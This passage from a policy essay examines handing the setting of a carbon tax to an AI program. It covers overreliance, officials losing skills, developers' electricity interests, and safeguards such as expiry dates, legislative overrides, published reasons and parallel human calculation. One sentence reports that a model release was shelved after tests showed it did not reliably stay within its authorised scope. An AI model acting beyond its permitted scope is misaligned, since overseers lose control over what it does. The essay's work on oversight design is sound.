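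The two results are compatible, since people can follow bad advice equally often whether it comes from a person or a machine. But a minister usually hears from several advisers, and their disagreement is a warning to look more closely that is missing when a program returns a single tax of $72.

Lack of time makes the problem worse. AI can shorten drafting from months to minutes, but checking a draft against the evidence, the statute and earlier court cases still takes about as long. The Transportation Department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. If each remaining lawyer receives five times as many drafts, they have a fifth as much time for each one.

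Officials can also lose the skill to check the AI's work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was an observational study, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. Officials would get even less practice with a carbon tax, because they set it only once a year. After a decade of approving the AI's figure, a ministry might employ nobody who had ever calculated one.

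### Developers who buy electricity

An algorithm may have no interests of its own, as Coglianese and Lehr claim, but the company that supplies it does. AI developers buy a great deal of electricity, and a carbon tax raises the price of electricity from coal and gas. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030.

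Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. It belongs to xAI, the maker of Grok. Running at full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours of electricity. If all that electricity came from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emissions would be about 3.3 million tonnes. Raising the carbon tax from $60 to $72 a tonne would then cost xAI about $40 million a year.

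That is a lot of money to save by changing one number, but it is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build such a site. A developer probably cares more about how soon it can connect to the grid and whether it may build its own gas plant. The conflict of interest is therefore greater if the program also approves power plants or decides who gets connected first. A company with long-term contracts for nuclear or solar power might instead welcome a high carbon tax, because its competitors would pay more of it.

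Developers can answer that AI also saves energy. Daily Sabah cites an International Energy Agency estimate that using AI across the economy could save 13.5 exajoules by 2035, about as much energy as Indonesia uses in a year. That is roughly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. But the savings depend on factories, drivers and households adopting the technology, and they don't reduce the developer's own energy bill. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find new reserves.

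Turkey's environment minister Murat Kurum, who presided over COP31, said before the summit that it was "time for governments to start setting the terms" on AI's energy use. A government that let a developer's model choose the carbon tax would let the developer help set those terms. It could reduce this conflict of interest by running a published optimizer on its own computers, or by barring suppliers with large electricity bills, though that would exclude most of the companies that build the most capable models.

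### Easy to overrule or hard to correct

The cement company in the earlier example builds its cleaner plant only if it thinks the promised price for 2040 is more likely than not to survive. Suppose a program takes over the tax in 2027, and parliament has a chance q of repealing the law in any given year. The chance that the law lasts the 13 years to 2040 is

(1 − q)¹³

At a 10% chance of repeal each year, this is only 25%, and the company doesn't build. At 5% it is 51%, just enough.

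Suppose the program contains an error, such as a damage function fitted to faulty data. If parliament has a 5% chance of correcting it in any year, the error will last 20 years on average. Some of its effects would outlast the correction. Carbon dioxide that companies emitted because the tax was too low would stay in the air, and a steelworks that closed because the tax was too high might never reopen.

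Governments can be slow to correct an automated system even when no law protects it. Mark and Morison list Australia's "Robodebt" scheme among the best-known failures. The government used averaged incomes to calculate welfare recipients' supposed debts, and demanded money from many people who owed nothing. The scheme ran for about four years before the government stopped it in 2019.

The ideal law would be hard to repeal for political convenience but easy to correct if it was wrong. But a government that wants cheaper petrol before an election will say it is correcting an error, and sometimes it will be right. Somebody has to judge whether it is, and will then hold much of the power that the law was supposed to give to the program.

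Overruling a program also depends on the program acting only within its powers. OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported. A carbon tax program, however, needs no access to other government systems. It can return a tax rate, and separate, simple software can reject any rate outside the range parliament has set.

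### Comparing the safeguards

An expiry date ends the program's authority unless parliament renews it. This helps when a program is doing badly but its opponents can't assemble a majority for repeal. It also creates uncertainty for investors. If the law runs for five years at a time from 2027, it needs two renewals before 2040. With an 80% chance of each, the law has a 64% chance of surviving until then, and the cement company builds. Three-year terms would require four renewals, reducing the chance to 41%, which is too low for the company to build. Parliament could reduce the uncertainty by keeping the last published price path in force after the program's authority expires.

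A legislative override is quicker, because parliament can reject a single year's tax without changing the law. How easy this is depends on the constitution. In Britain, an ordinary majority could do it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an agency's decision without passing a new law, which the president may veto. A president who liked the program's tax could therefore keep it unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override the veto.

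Governments could keep the override easy and still reassure the cement company by signing the long-term contracts that Helm and Hepburn proposed. Parliament could then lower the tax for everyone else, while the company kept its agreed payment for each tonne it cut. Contracts suit large plants with measurable emissions, but would be much less practical for millions of households choosing between a gas boiler and a heat pump.

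Publishing the reasons for a carbon tax doesn't hurt investors and makes the tax easier to predict. But agencies often resist disclosure. Mark and Morison report that the Dutch public register lists only 5% of the AI systems the government has reported using, and that France's family benefits agency at first refused to release its scoring code because it might help fraudsters. In the United States, an agency might be able to withhold a contractor's trade secrets. Publishing how a carbon tax is set wouldn't help fraudsters in this way, so a government could refuse to buy any system whose workings it can't publish. The reasons would be more useful if they also showed the tax under other assumptions, such as $60 at a higher discount rate and $110 at a lower one.

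Reasons help only if somebody can judge them, which is the argument for having people do their own analysis alongside the AI's. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) proposes using AI in local housing and climate policy but leaves the final decision to people. In one imagined case, residents notice that the AI's estimate of housing needs has overlooked the area's many domestic workers. Officials reviewing a carbon tax would also need to notice what is missing, and they are more likely to do so if they have done some of the analysis themselves.

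A ministry could require its own economists to calculate a tax before they see the program's figure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but people liked them least. The ministry could also put deliberate errors in some of the program's reports to see whether anyone notices. That would have shown whether the Polish clerks who approved nearly all the recommendations were still reading them.

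A small team of economists would cost very little compared with the revenue from a national carbon tax. Parliament could also give their work legal effect. If the law allowed a gap of no more than $5, and the team calculated a tax of $63 while the program calculated $72, the old tax of $60 would stay in place until parliament voted on the difference.
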